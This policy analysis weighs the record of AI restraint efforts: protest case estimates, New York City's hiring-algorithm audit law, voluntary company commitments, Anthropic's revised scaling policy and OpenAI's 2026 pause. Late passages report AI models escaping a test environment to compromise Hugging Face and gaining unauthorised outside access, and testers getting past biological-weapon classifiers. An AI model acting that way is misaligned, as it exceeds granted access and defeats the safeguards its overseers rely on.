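Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, gives the most explicit estimates of the effects of protest, which he defined to include open letters and other public advocacy. He looked for technologies with commercial or geopolitical momentum like AI's, opponents with similar motives, and protests that might have influenced the outcome. He spent two to four hours on each case and disclosed that he had joined AI protests himself. The table shows how much he estimated protest raised the chance of each outcome.

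| Outcome | Percentage points added by protest |
|---|---|
| Harvard cancels a geoengineering test, SCoPEx | 30–60 |
| British researchers cancel another, SPICE | 10–30 |
| Kazakhstan gives up nuclear weapons | 5–15 |
| Sweden abandons its nuclear weapons programme | 1–15 |
| Reagan moves towards a nuclear freeze | 20–40 |
| Arms treaties follow | 5–15 |
| UK makes specific emissions cuts | 40–70 |
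| Germany phases out nuclear power | 10–30 |
| Countries ban CFCs in the late 1970s | 5–25 |
| Stricter international CFC rules from 1990 | 1–10 |
| Europe stops approving new genetically modified crops | 30–50 |

Harrison originally defined protest's influence as 100% minus the chance that the restraint would have happened without protest. A reader pointed out that this assumes that protest makes restraint certain. If a restraint had a 20% chance without protest and a 50% chance with it, protest's influence would be 80 percentage points under the original definition, even though protest added only 30. Harrison then changed the definition to the difference between the two probabilities.

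The estimates are guesses, but the two about international agreements are among the lowest, which fits the failures of 1946 and 2026.

### Why the counts give a weak base rate

Like GiveWell's list of policy successes, these lists omit the failures. Harrison's list includes four outcomes on nuclear weapons but not the failed Baruch Plan. The success rate would be 50% if the eleven outcomes in the table came from 22 attempts, but 5% if they came from 220. Nobody knows the number of attempts, because historians rarely study campaigns that changed nothing.

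People forget some successful protests too. One of Harrison's readers suggested that this is because the technology looks doomed in retrospect, and Harrison agreed. For example, the US Senate cut funding for the Boeing 2707, a supersonic airliner, in 1971 after more than 30 groups had lobbied against it. Harrison left this case out partly because technical problems and rising costs may have mattered more than the lobbying. Forgotten failures probably outnumber forgotten successes, but nobody has counted either.

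The cases also differ widely in how much anyone stood to lose. SCoPEx was a university experiment. German energy companies stood to gain about €73 billion from longer lives for their nuclear plants, so stopping them was a more impressive result. CFCs were valuable, but DuPont, a leading producer, expected to profit from substitutes. US officials also had a strong national reason to act. By one estimate, the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on CFCs, would have brought the country $3.5 trillion in benefits for $21 billion in costs even if no other country had complied. Few of the listed technologies had as much commercial and military value as AI has now. Harrison's own comparison is out of date because it valued OpenAI at about $30 billion and Anthropic at about $5 billion, and both companies are now worth many times more.

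Researchers usually decide what counts as success after they know the result. About ten countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than could build them, and AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* treats this as evidence that restraint partly worked. Someone who had asked in 1946 for UN ownership of all nuclear material would have called ten nuclear-armed countries a failure. Europe's halt on new genetically modified crops succeeded if the goal was to keep them out of European fields, but failed if it was to stop the technology, since US farmers grow more than 70 million hectares of them.

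### Which technology AI resembles

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, argued in *The Coming Wave* (2023) that AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity and printing, which spread through the whole economy. He wrote that for such technologies "proliferation is the default". The Ottoman Empire had no printing press until 1727 and Japan's rulers shut out the world for almost 300 years, but both societies eventually adopted what they had resisted. On this view, the chance of stopping AI permanently is close to zero.

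Harrison replied that even a short delay might be vital for safety, and that Suleyman's examples include delays of centuries. He also argued that the technology most like AI need not be the best comparison for efforts to restrain it. Individual tinkerers developed many of the older technologies, whereas a few large companies build frontier AI amid rivalry between the United States and China. This second argument seems only half right, because a few companies are easier to regulate than thousands of tinkerers, but great-power rivalry defeated the Baruch Plan.

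Harrison thought genetically modified crops might be the closest match to AI, because companies expected large profits and no disaster had turned the public against them. One reader preferred the comparison with geoengineering, where opponents acted before anyone had deployed the technology. Another thought AI was more like the railways, and that policymakers would treat it like CFCs only if scientists reached a clear consensus about the danger.

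Zaidi and Dafoe listed reasons why even nuclear weapons are a poor match for AI. Private companies lead AI development, the technology is already in wide use, and outsiders would find it harder to verify compliance. A country gains little from more nuclear weapons once it can retaliate after any attack, while AI's strategic value has no obvious limit. These differences make AI look harder to control than nuclear weapons. But they also thought that today's great powers know more about each other and have less directly opposed interests than the United States and the Soviet Union did, which would make control easier.

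Suleyman's comparison suggests that the chance of a binding international limit on AI within five years is 1% or less. The CFC comparison might justify 20%, though even there 13 years passed between the first scientific warning in 1974 and the Montreal Protocol. The Baruch Plan and the autonomous weapons campaign are closer matches, because both needed the consent of military rivals, and both missed their goals. But two failures in two attempts constrain the estimate very little, and Prieto's method gives a 90% interval from about 2% to 63%. An estimate of around 5% seems reasonable, given how many of the obstacles of 1946 remain, and anyone whose estimate is much higher than 10% should be able to explain why the leading military powers would agree.

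The right comparison also depends on the measure. A state law that makes companies report incidents doesn't need any foreign government's consent, so the Baruch Plan's failure is almost no evidence against it. The scientists' victory on civilian control is a better guide. A worldwide pause with inspections, like the Baruch Plan, would need rival governments to trust each other with their most valuable technology.

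## New York City's law on hiring algorithms

Local Law 144 governs software that helps employers in New York City decide whom to hire or promote. The city council passed it in late 2021, and when it took effect in July 2023, New York became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. It is probably the AI law whose effects researchers have measured most directly, because employers must publish documents that anyone can look for. The law came out of concern about discrimination, so it provides little evidence of how well the AI safety movement judges its own chances of success. But many proposals for frontier models also depend on independent audits and public disclosure.

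### What the law was supposed to do

An employer that uses a covered tool must have an independent auditor test it every year for bias by race and sex, post a summary of the results on its website, and tell applicants that software will assess them. The fine for a violation is $500 to $1,500 a day. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can keep using a tool that does badly in its audit.

Laurie Cumbo sponsored the bill in early 2020. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) sets out the theory of change behind it. Applicants would see which employers used biased tools and could apply elsewhere. The published figures would also expose employers to action by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces laws against job discrimination. Employers would respond by choosing fairer tools or using none, and the demand for audits would create a market for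 auditors. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) describes the law's aim more simply, as combating discrimination in hiring.

The law required employers only to measure bias in their hiring software and publish the result, but some journalists wrongly expected it to require more. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2023 headline that said companies would have to prove their software "isn't sexist or racist".

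### How the rules narrowed its scope

The council left the details to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which held two rounds of public comment and postponed the law twice. The statute covered tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the department's final rules of April 2023, a tool does this only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way.

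Suppose one employer gives a program's score 45% of the weight in its hiring decisions and an interview 35%. The law covers that employer. A competitor that uses the same program but gives the score and the interview 40% each doesn't have to audit the program, as long as it never uses the score to overrule other conclusions. An applicant to both companies would have the law's protection at only one, and would have no way of knowing which.

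The research institute Data & Society warned in its *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* that the draft definition was narrower than the council had intended and could weaken the law. Employers' groups lobbied for a narrow definition. According to earlier research that Gerchick and colleagues summarise, industry lobbying influenced both the definition and the decision to leave out other grounds of discrimination, such as disability and age. The law had therefore lost much of its substance before the city could enforce it.

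The city also regulated only employers, although most of them lease their tools from software vendors. A city has power over employers within its borders but not over a developer based elsewhere. As a result, the companies responsible for audits often lacked access to their tools' training data and inner workings.

### What an audit calculates

Some tools sort applicants into those who advance and those who do not. For these tools, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants who advance. The auditor then divides that rate by the rate of the group with the highest rate to get the impact ratio.

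| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 100 | 100 |
| Advanced | 50 | 45 |
| Selection rate | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Impact ratio | 1.00 | 0.90 |

Under the "four-fifths rule", a federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination and may justify an investigation. If only 35 women had advanced, the ratio would have been 0.7. Local Law 144 requires auditors to calculate this ratio but doesn't require employers to reach 0.8.

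Other tools give each applicant a score. For these, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scored above the median for all applicants. This can hide a large disparity, because few employers set their cut-off at the median. If a tool scored half of the women above the median but hardly any in the top tenth, the ratio in the audit would be close to 1, even for an employer that interviewed only the top tenth.

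### Counting the audits

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues recruited 155 Cornell University students to look for audits and notices as a job applicant would. The students checked 391 employers and spent up to 30 minutes on each. Most of the employers had recently hired Cornell graduates, so the sample leans towards professional jobs.

| Employers | Checked | Posted an audit report | Posted a notice |
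|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

The figures don't show that about 95% of these employers broke the law. An employer with no visible audit may not use such a tool, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition. It may be waiting for an auditor, may have posted the report where it is hard to find, or may have seen the results and chosen not to post them. The students also did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants.

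Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". Outsiders can count the employers that comply, but they can't count violations because they don't know which employers the law covers. The compliance rate is therefore very uncertain. It would be about 5% if all 267 employers with jobs in the city used covered tools, but 50% if only 28 did, including the 14 that posted audits.

Consumer Reports emailed the companies on the researchers' behalf. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Many may have been right, but the law provides no formal way to challenge an employer's decision that it is exempt. California's threshold for reporting AI incidents later left a comparable gap.

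Employers also had a reason not to publish their audits. The disclosure duty was supposed to work partly through fear of the EEOC, but that fear probably also discouraged disclosure. At $1,500 a day, a single violation costs at most $547,500 a year, while a published ratio of 0.6 could help someone bring a far more expensive discrimination case. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though possibly because it had stopped using the tool.

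The study covers only the law's first few months, when some employers were still looking for auditors. Data & Society researchers took part in it, so it isn't a fully independent test of the institute's warning about scope. But the count was still low in November 2024. After searching for more than a year, Gerchick and colleagues, two of whom worked for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), had found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. According to an industry report, more than 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software, which often includes automated screening.

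### What the published audits contained

That longer search found 44 reports containing 116 audits. In 53% of the audits, at least one group had an impact ratio below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, not by sex alone. The 53% figure can be consistent with the Cornell study, in which nearly all of 386 published ratios were above 0.8. Each audit contains many ratios, so a small share of low ones can be spread over half of the audits.

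The true figures could be considerably worse or better, because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter by assuming that every applicant with missing data belonged to the group in question:

selected / (applied + missing) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + missing) / (applied + missing)

If another 40 people had applied in the example above without stating their sex, and all 40 were women who didn't advance, the women's selection rate would be 45/140, or 0.32, and their impact ratio would fall from 0.90 to 0.64. If all 40 were women who advanced, the ratio would rise to 1.21. Under the first of these extreme assumptions, 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.8. The share fell to 28% when the researchers assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others.

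Some audits had little to do with real hiring. The rules let an auditor pool data from several employers, so a company can post an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. Auditors may also use test data when they don't have enough real data, and 16% of the reports used test data. In at least one case, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator. Most of these practices were lawful, so wider coverage and stricter enforcement would have produced more audits without making them much more informative.

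Applicants were unlikely to learn much from the reports. The Cornell students often failed to find one after clicking through an average of 19 pages, and none of the reports they found explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply. The reports also did not cover how fairly the employer's human recruiters chose, so applicants could not tell whether they would face more bias by avoiding the software.

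### Enforcement

The department responsible for enforcing the law was not well prepared to do so. In June 2025 its commissioner told the city council that the department was not expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the work. The commissioner also said that it had received few complaints and would continue with an "education-first approach" (Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

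In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement and called it ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the state's auditors found at least 17 potential violations among the same 32 companies where city officials had found one problem. The auditors also called the city's hotline with test complaints; 75% of the calls never reached the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer.

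All 32 companies came from lists of employers that had already published an audit. The 17 potential violations therefore came from employers that had at least tried to comply, and the comparison doesn't cover the much larger number that posted no audit. The low number of complaints is also weak evidence of compliance, because the hotline lost most of the test calls and applicants can rarely tell whether a covered tool has assessed them.

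The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better handling of complaints and more use of the city's technical experts. But it declined to investigate why complaints were so rare, to look for violations that no one had reported, or to investigate all of the 17 fully (Timko and Schmidt, whose firm conducts audits under the law, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). The department could have done more. Wright and colleagues had written that the law gave it no power to start its own investigations, but the Comptroller concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement. At the very least, officials could read what employers had posted, as they did when they reviewed the 32 companies.

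Enforcement may have become stronger in 2026. The new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani gave the department more money and staff. In November, the law firm WilmerHale's client alert *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) listed algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advised companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. In May, a council member introduced a bill to create an AI oversight office within the department (intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 919* (2026)). More staff could find bad audits and missing notices, but they would have a harder time with employers that claim exemption, as long as the 2023 definition remains.

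### Whether hiring became fairer

There is some evidence that the law changed what employers do. One company told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using automated tools for jobs in New York City, though it still used them elsewhere. The researchers thought the law was most likely to work this way, by making employers consider what their tools do and whether they need them. That is plausible, but a few employers' accounts can't show how often this happened.

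Nobody knows whether discrimination fell. Finding out would require hiring results from before and after July 2023, ideally with comparable employers outside the city, and the law doesn't require anyone to collect those results. The audits are a poor substitute because they usually measure one step in hiring rather than who gets the job. They are also hard to compare over time. Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and some successors appeared to reuse the earlier data. Even if every employer had stopped using the software, hiring would have become fairer only if the people who replaced it were less biased. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect hiring, but only for the city's own employees.

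The law's influence elsewhere has been mixed. Connecticut's framework, which is based partly on New York's, takes effect in October 2027. It requires employers to notify applicants but not to audit their tools, although courts may consider evidence of bias testing in discrimination cases. Illinois has gone further than New York in one respect. Since January 2026, it has banned the use of AI that has a discriminatory effect on employment decisions. Its detailed rules on notices were still unfinished in June, according to *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026).

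## Voluntary safety commitments by AI companies

A company can adopt a safety commitment without a legislative vote, so the commitment avoids the stage at which most bills fail. For the same reason, the company can usually weaken it at any time. Since 2023, AI companies have made many such commitments, some to governments and some in their own policies, and the time to fulfill a few of them has now arrived.

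### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight promises to the Biden administration, and nine more companies had joined them by July 2024. Among other things, they promised to red-team their models, to report what the models can and cannot do, and to protect model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy to run a model. There were no penalties for breaking the promises, and the White House set up no way to check whether the companies kept them.

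In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each worded as in the original text. For example, they split the promise to research risks to society into four indicators, including whether the company takes steps to protect children. They searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024 and awarded a point whenever they found enough evidence that the company had met an indicator.

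The 16 companies averaged 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83% (25 of the 30 indicators), and Apple scored lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had the six highest scores, all at least 60%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and eleven scored zero. The other five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) therefore averaged only a little over 50% on that promise.

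A company can get a high overall score without having dealt with the most serious risks. Public reporting has seven indicators and weight security has three, so a company could score 90% without publishing any evidence that it protects its model weights.

A low score is also hard to interpret because the study, like the counts of audits under New York's hiring law, included only public evidence. No promise except the one on public reporting required the companies to publish anything, and describing how they protect their model weights might help someone steal them. Some signatories largely don't develop models, so they have few weights to protect. Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off.

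The study can't show how much the commitments changed what companies did. Companies that signed early scored higher, but they included the largest developers, which had commercial reasons to test their models anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments require companies to report what they did as a result, partly so that outsiders can tell whether anything changed.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks from their most capable models. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026) reports that twelve companies had such a framework by early 2026. Those twelve may include companies that didn't sign in Seoul, so dividing twelve by sixteen doesn't give the compliance rate. Publishing a framework is also much easier than following it when doing so becomes expensive.

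### Anthropic grades its own theory of change

Anthropic had published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. The policy relied on if-then commitments, promises to add a given safeguard, or to stop, if a model reaches a given capability. For instance, if a model could help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would need stronger protections against misuse and theft. The policy grouped safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because they concerned models still several generations away.

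In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a very different version 3.0. In the announcement, Anthropic (2026) assessed each of four effects it had hoped for in 2023.

| Hoped-for effect | How it would work | Anthropic's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Internal forcing function | Staff treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model, so they finish them sooner | Worked: the company built and ran its ASL-3 safeguards |
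| Race to the top | Rivals adopt similar policies, which become industry standards or laws | Largely worked: OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within months, and some laws now require published frameworks |
| Consensus about risk | Evidence that a model has crossed a threshold persuades other companies and governments to act | Mostly failed: the evidence was too ambiguous |
| Government action | Governments help with safeguards that are too hard for one company | Had not happened: governments moved slowly and the US put competitiveness first |

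Few organisations publish this kind of assessment, and Anthropic deserves credit for admitting two failures. But it attributes the successes to its policy and the failures mainly to politics and immature science. A commenter on *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objected that Anthropic had hardly tried to create a consensus. The commenter had expected the company to announce that its commitments had been triggered, admit that nobody could tell whether the models were dangerous, and ask governments to step in.

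The race to the top is harder to judge than Anthropic's verdict suggests. Rivals adopted similar documents, but Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, described their substantive uptake as "somewhat limited" in an exchange reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, an early post in favour of such policies, predicted that they would make effective regulation easier to introduce. This was at least partly right, since California's SB 53 made published frameworks compulsory. So far, though, such laws have mostly required companies to do what the leading ones were already doing.

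The policies may also have displaced stronger laws. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, argued that people had used the RSP to make the case for voluntary commitments when governments were more willing to consider tougher regulation. Thomas replied that the aim had been to show that if-then commitments worked so that governments could write them into law. Both could be right, and nobody can observe what legislators would have done in 2023 without the RSP.

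### The zone of ambiguity

An if-then commitment needs a test that shows whether a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic found that its tests often could not settle this, and called the problem a "zone of ambiguity". Its models began to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing them was not enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time the trials finish.

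Anthropic responded by applying the stricter safeguards whenever it could not rule out that a model needed them. This is a sensible rule for a company's own models, but such uncertainty is a weak argument for asking rivals or governments to accept the same burdens.

The threshold for automating AI research had the same problem. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it. But Anthropic (2026) conceded in its policy's change log that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

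Ambiguous tests are especially risky when the people who interpret them have a stake in the result. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to either stop or build safeguards that it thought no company could build alone, so its staff had a strong incentive to conclude that the model was still below the threshold. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic cited this incentive as one of its justifications for changing the policy.

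### What version 3.0 removed and added

| | Before | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Anthropic would pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place | No commitment to pause |
| Future safeguards | Tiers for two levels beyond current capabilities | Safeguards for the next level only |
| Security against theft by states | Anthropic's own commitment at higher capability levels | A recommendation for the whole industry |
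| Model that can do an entry-level AI researcher's job | Anthropic must make a case that it has reduced the risks to an acceptable level | No such duty; the industry should make a "strong argument" at a higher threshold |
| Overall risk | No regular assessment | A Risk Report every three to six months, which also covers internal models that pose significant extra risk |
| Safety goals | Mostly requirements tied to thresholds | A public Roadmap of non-binding goals |

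Version 3.0 kept the ASL-3 safeguards Anthropic already had in place and added a promise to try to match a rival's safeguards if they are more effective and the cost is similar.

Anthropic dropped the pause mainly because it thought that stopping alone would not make the world safer. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Earlier versions of the policy had partly allowed for this. Under the 2023 version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, extended this exception to any rival about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. If Anthropic used the exception, it had to acknowledge the danger and press the US government to act. Version 3.0 allows Anthropic to be the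 first company to pass a threshold without the stronger safeguards.

Williams and Freund at first disliked the change, then came to view it more favourably. They already thought a pause was unlikely, and they preferred Anthropic to be honest about this rather than make a promise it would not keep. They also valued the Risk Reports, because no other frontier company gave a structured explanation of why it had decided to proceed. But they noted that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and that outside review is required only in narrow circumstances. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually without ever setting off an alarm.

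The new goals have had some effect. By April 2026 Anthropic had met two of them, which were to launch ambitious security research projects and to write an internal report on data retention. Neither required it to delay a model, so meeting them provides little evidence about what it would do if pursuing a goal hurt its business.

### Whether Anthropic had promised to pause

Holden Karnofsky (2026) defended the new version of Anthropic's policy in a LessWrong post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He had helped devise such policies in 2023, and later joined Anthropic and led the work on version 3.0. He is also married to one of the company's founders. Commenters on the post argued at length about whether Anthropic had broken a promise.

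Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said that it had. He reported that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company like Ulysses tied to the mast. He also cited an old written exchange in which a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, had replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the policy.

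Hubinger answered that he had only been describing what the policy said at the time, not claiming that it would never change. Habryka found this unconvincing, because a company has not committed itself to anything if it can rewrite the commitment once it becomes inconvenient. A commenter called aysja also objected that people had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, but not to remove the if-then structure that had persuaded many of them to support the policy.

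Karnofsky replied that he had always expected a new kind of policy to change fundamentally. His earlier writing had presented such commitments mainly as a route to regulation, and had suggested escape clauses. He accepted that the complaints about broken promises were probably partly true, but said he had seen few specific examples of who had promised what. Habryka agreed that Karnofsky himself had been consistent.

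Anthropic's statements mostly support Habryka. When it released the second version, it described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards" (*Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*). A reader of the announcement would reasonably have concluded that Anthropic intended to stop if it could not make a model safe, although the policy allowed Anthropic to revise it and the escape clause made the promise conditional. Williams and Freund also think Anthropic gave the impression of a binding commitment and failed to correct it.

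Several people conceded that they had been wrong about something:

- Drake Thomas wrote that the way employees had presented the commitments in 2023 and 2024 reflected "pretty poor judgement", and counted himself among those who "acted poorly in hindsight".
- Sam Bowman, also of Anthropic, admitted that the company had "misjudged" how favourable conditions would be by 2026 for regulation and for cooperation between companies.
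- One commenter told Habryka, "I think your perspective on RSPs aged better than mine", and promised to explain why, while still disagreeing with much of his argument.
- Hubinger said that people should now "downweight" the theory behind RSPs, because it had depended on regulation that had become extremely unlikely. He did not concede that his earlier statements were misleading.

### Who had predicted the change

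Eliezer Yudkowsky claimed to have foreseen the change, writing that he had never had the "tiniest credence" in the RSP and asking people to notice how often his cynicism turned out to be right. A reader searched for a written prediction by Yudkowsky that the policy was empty and found none. Another replied that Yudkowsky had clearly made such predictions in a conversation with Anthropic staff at a 2024 conference, in front of at least 30 people. That is some evidence, but the predictions can't be scored because nobody recorded how confident he was or what else he predicted that day.

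Habryka says he made a more specific prediction, repeatedly telling people online and at events that Anthropic would change its security requirement before it had to meet it. Anthropic employees had told him that the company aimed to protect its most capable models from state-backed hackers and would pause if it could not, but he thought this level of protection was unachievable. Version 3.0 made such a change before the requirement had to be met. Hubinger, by contrast, had seen a substantial chance that the commitments would one day force Anthropic to pause. Habryka set up a prediction market on whether this would happen, and by April 2026 the probability there was about 0%.

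There is one explicit probability from the policy's early months, in *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*, a dialogue from late 2023. One participant gave about a 60% chance that Anthropic would work out ASL-4 tests and some specific safeguards within two years, provided that no model had triggered ASL-3 by then. The other roughly agreed, but feared that the policy would win Anthropic the support of safety advocates and then "never really" materialise. A model did trigger ASL-3 within the two years, so the forecast no longer applied. Anthropic still described its higher levels as largely undefined in 2026, so if we scored the forecast anyway, its Brier score would be 0.36. That is worse than the 0.25 a 50% forecast would get, but it is only one forecast.

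The zone of ambiguity seems to have surprised almost everyone. One reader asked whether anybody had predicted that companies would lose the ability to rule out a danger well before they could show it was real, and nobody gave a clear example. The 2023 dialogue came fairly close to predicting this. One participant thought reasonably good tests for ASL-3 and ASL-4 should be possible, while the other complained that such policies exaggerated how well anyone could tell when AI would become dangerous. But the sceptic worried mainly that companies would game the tests, and less that honest tests would be inconclusive.

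Supporters of the RSP mainly overestimated political will. Karnofsky noted that the policy appeared when the prospects for strong regulation were near their peak, and that anyone extrapolating from 2023 would have expected a very different 2026. He added that this was an even stronger criticism of people who had campaigned for an immediate pause. Habryka disagreed, arguing that legislators had shown more interest in direct measures, such as making developers liable for harm, than in if-then rules. Neither approach had produced the regulation its supporters wanted, so critics who were right about the RSP were not necessarily right about what to do instead.

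### The safeguards of May 2025

Anthropic kept one demanding promise when it activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. These protect mainly against people with modest resources who want help with chemical or biological weapons. For this purpose, the company had developed classifiers, programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material.

In the same month, Anthropic also made the standard slightly easier to meet by amending its policy so that ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. Previously, the standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

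People disagree about how much protection the classifiers provide. Habryka estimated that someone could get past any model's defences with about ten hours of effort, which would hardly delay a serious attacker. Another commenter pointed out that his example involved a chemical weapon, which the protections didn't cover at the time. The testers behind that example later got past the biological filters too. They said it took roughly 40 person-hours and that the flaw no longer worked after they reported it. Even 40 hours is a small obstacle for a determined group, but monitoring may catch people who have to make many attempts.

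Karnofsky has the strong impression that Anthropic gave these safeguards such priority because of the RSP, since blocking a few rare kinds of misuse is an odd goal for a business. This is plausible, and he saw the decisions from inside, though he is hardly neutral. Some other companies have since built similar classifiers. If they copied Anthropic, the RSP's effect extended beyond Anthropic's own models. If they would have built them anyway, Anthropic might have done so too without the RSP, perhaps later. The RSP most likely made the safeguards arrive sooner and work better.

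Cost probably explains why Anthropic kept this promise and dropped the later ones. It says it could implement ASL-3 alone and at reasonable cost. The higher levels seemed to require protection against the most capable state hackers, which the research organisation RAND considered "currently not possible". Anthropic removed those requirements before any model required it to either meet them or stop.

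### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

OpenAI's version of the RSP is the Preparedness Framework. A model reaches the framework's "Critical" level of hacking ability if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was developing, had reached this level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, as Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

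On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had also paused some training for two weeks. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the framework had committed the company to pausing development at the Critical level, and this was the first time it had paused any development over safety. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models it intended to release, and held back its largest planned training run. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its research and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

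OpenAI continued smaller-scale training while the large run was stopped, and restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level and judged its safeguards sufficient for release (OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026)).

The framework probably doesn't explain all of this, because OpenAI's models had already escaped a test environment in July and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Astra was not involved in that incident. The company's two statements make it possible to roughly separate the likely causes.

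| What OpenAI did | Likely main cause |
|---|---|
| Stopped running frontier models on some research tasks that used code or internet tools | The Hugging Face incident |
| Paused some training for two weeks | The incident, according to *Path to Astra* |
| Held back its largest training run until 28 August | Probably both |
| Paused Astra work that did not meet the new security requirements | The framework |
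| Monitored all use of Astra with tools from 7 August | The framework |
| Delayed Astra's release | Mostly the framework |

The two-week pause got the most attention, but the restrictions on Astra are better evidence that commitments bind. A company whose models have just broken into another company's systems has good reasons to stop and repair its own security, whatever it promised earlier. The Astra restrictions, by contrast, began when OpenAI decided that the model might be Critical. But OpenAI was also under other pressure to restrict the model. It was preparing to sell shares to the public and faced a voluntary government review. Several senior safety staff had recently left, and Andrew Freedman, who heads the AI safety non-profit Fathom, argued that more researchers would have left without a pause (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026)).

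Anthropic provides a rough comparison. In February it had dropped its commitment to pause, and four days before OpenAI's announcement it said that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. OpenAI, which still had a pause commitment, paused some work, and Anthropic did not. This fits the view that commitments matter, but Anthropic had not had the same kind of incident. Its models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during testing, but only after someone had mistakenly given them internet access. Anthropic's safeguards may also have been better than OpenAI's.

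The episode counts against some of the sceptics' predictions. After Anthropic's revision, Yudkowsky wrote that he could recall only one exception to the rule that when AI companies promise to do something safe and expensive later, "they renege as soon as the bill comes due". Six months later, OpenAI made a real but modest sacrifice by pausing. Karnofsky had predicted that no frontier company would slow down significantly because of such a policy. He may still be right, since the pause lasted only weeks and was partly due to the July incident. He had also expected a company that paused alone to look "deluded and over-alarmist". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, instead called the pause a positive sign and a possible guide for the future, although the incident had made the danger much easier to believe.

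OpenAI is now rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from 2023. In the next version, OpenAI could keep the requirement that slowed Astra or drop it as Anthropic did.

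## California's frontier AI laws and the incident they did not cover

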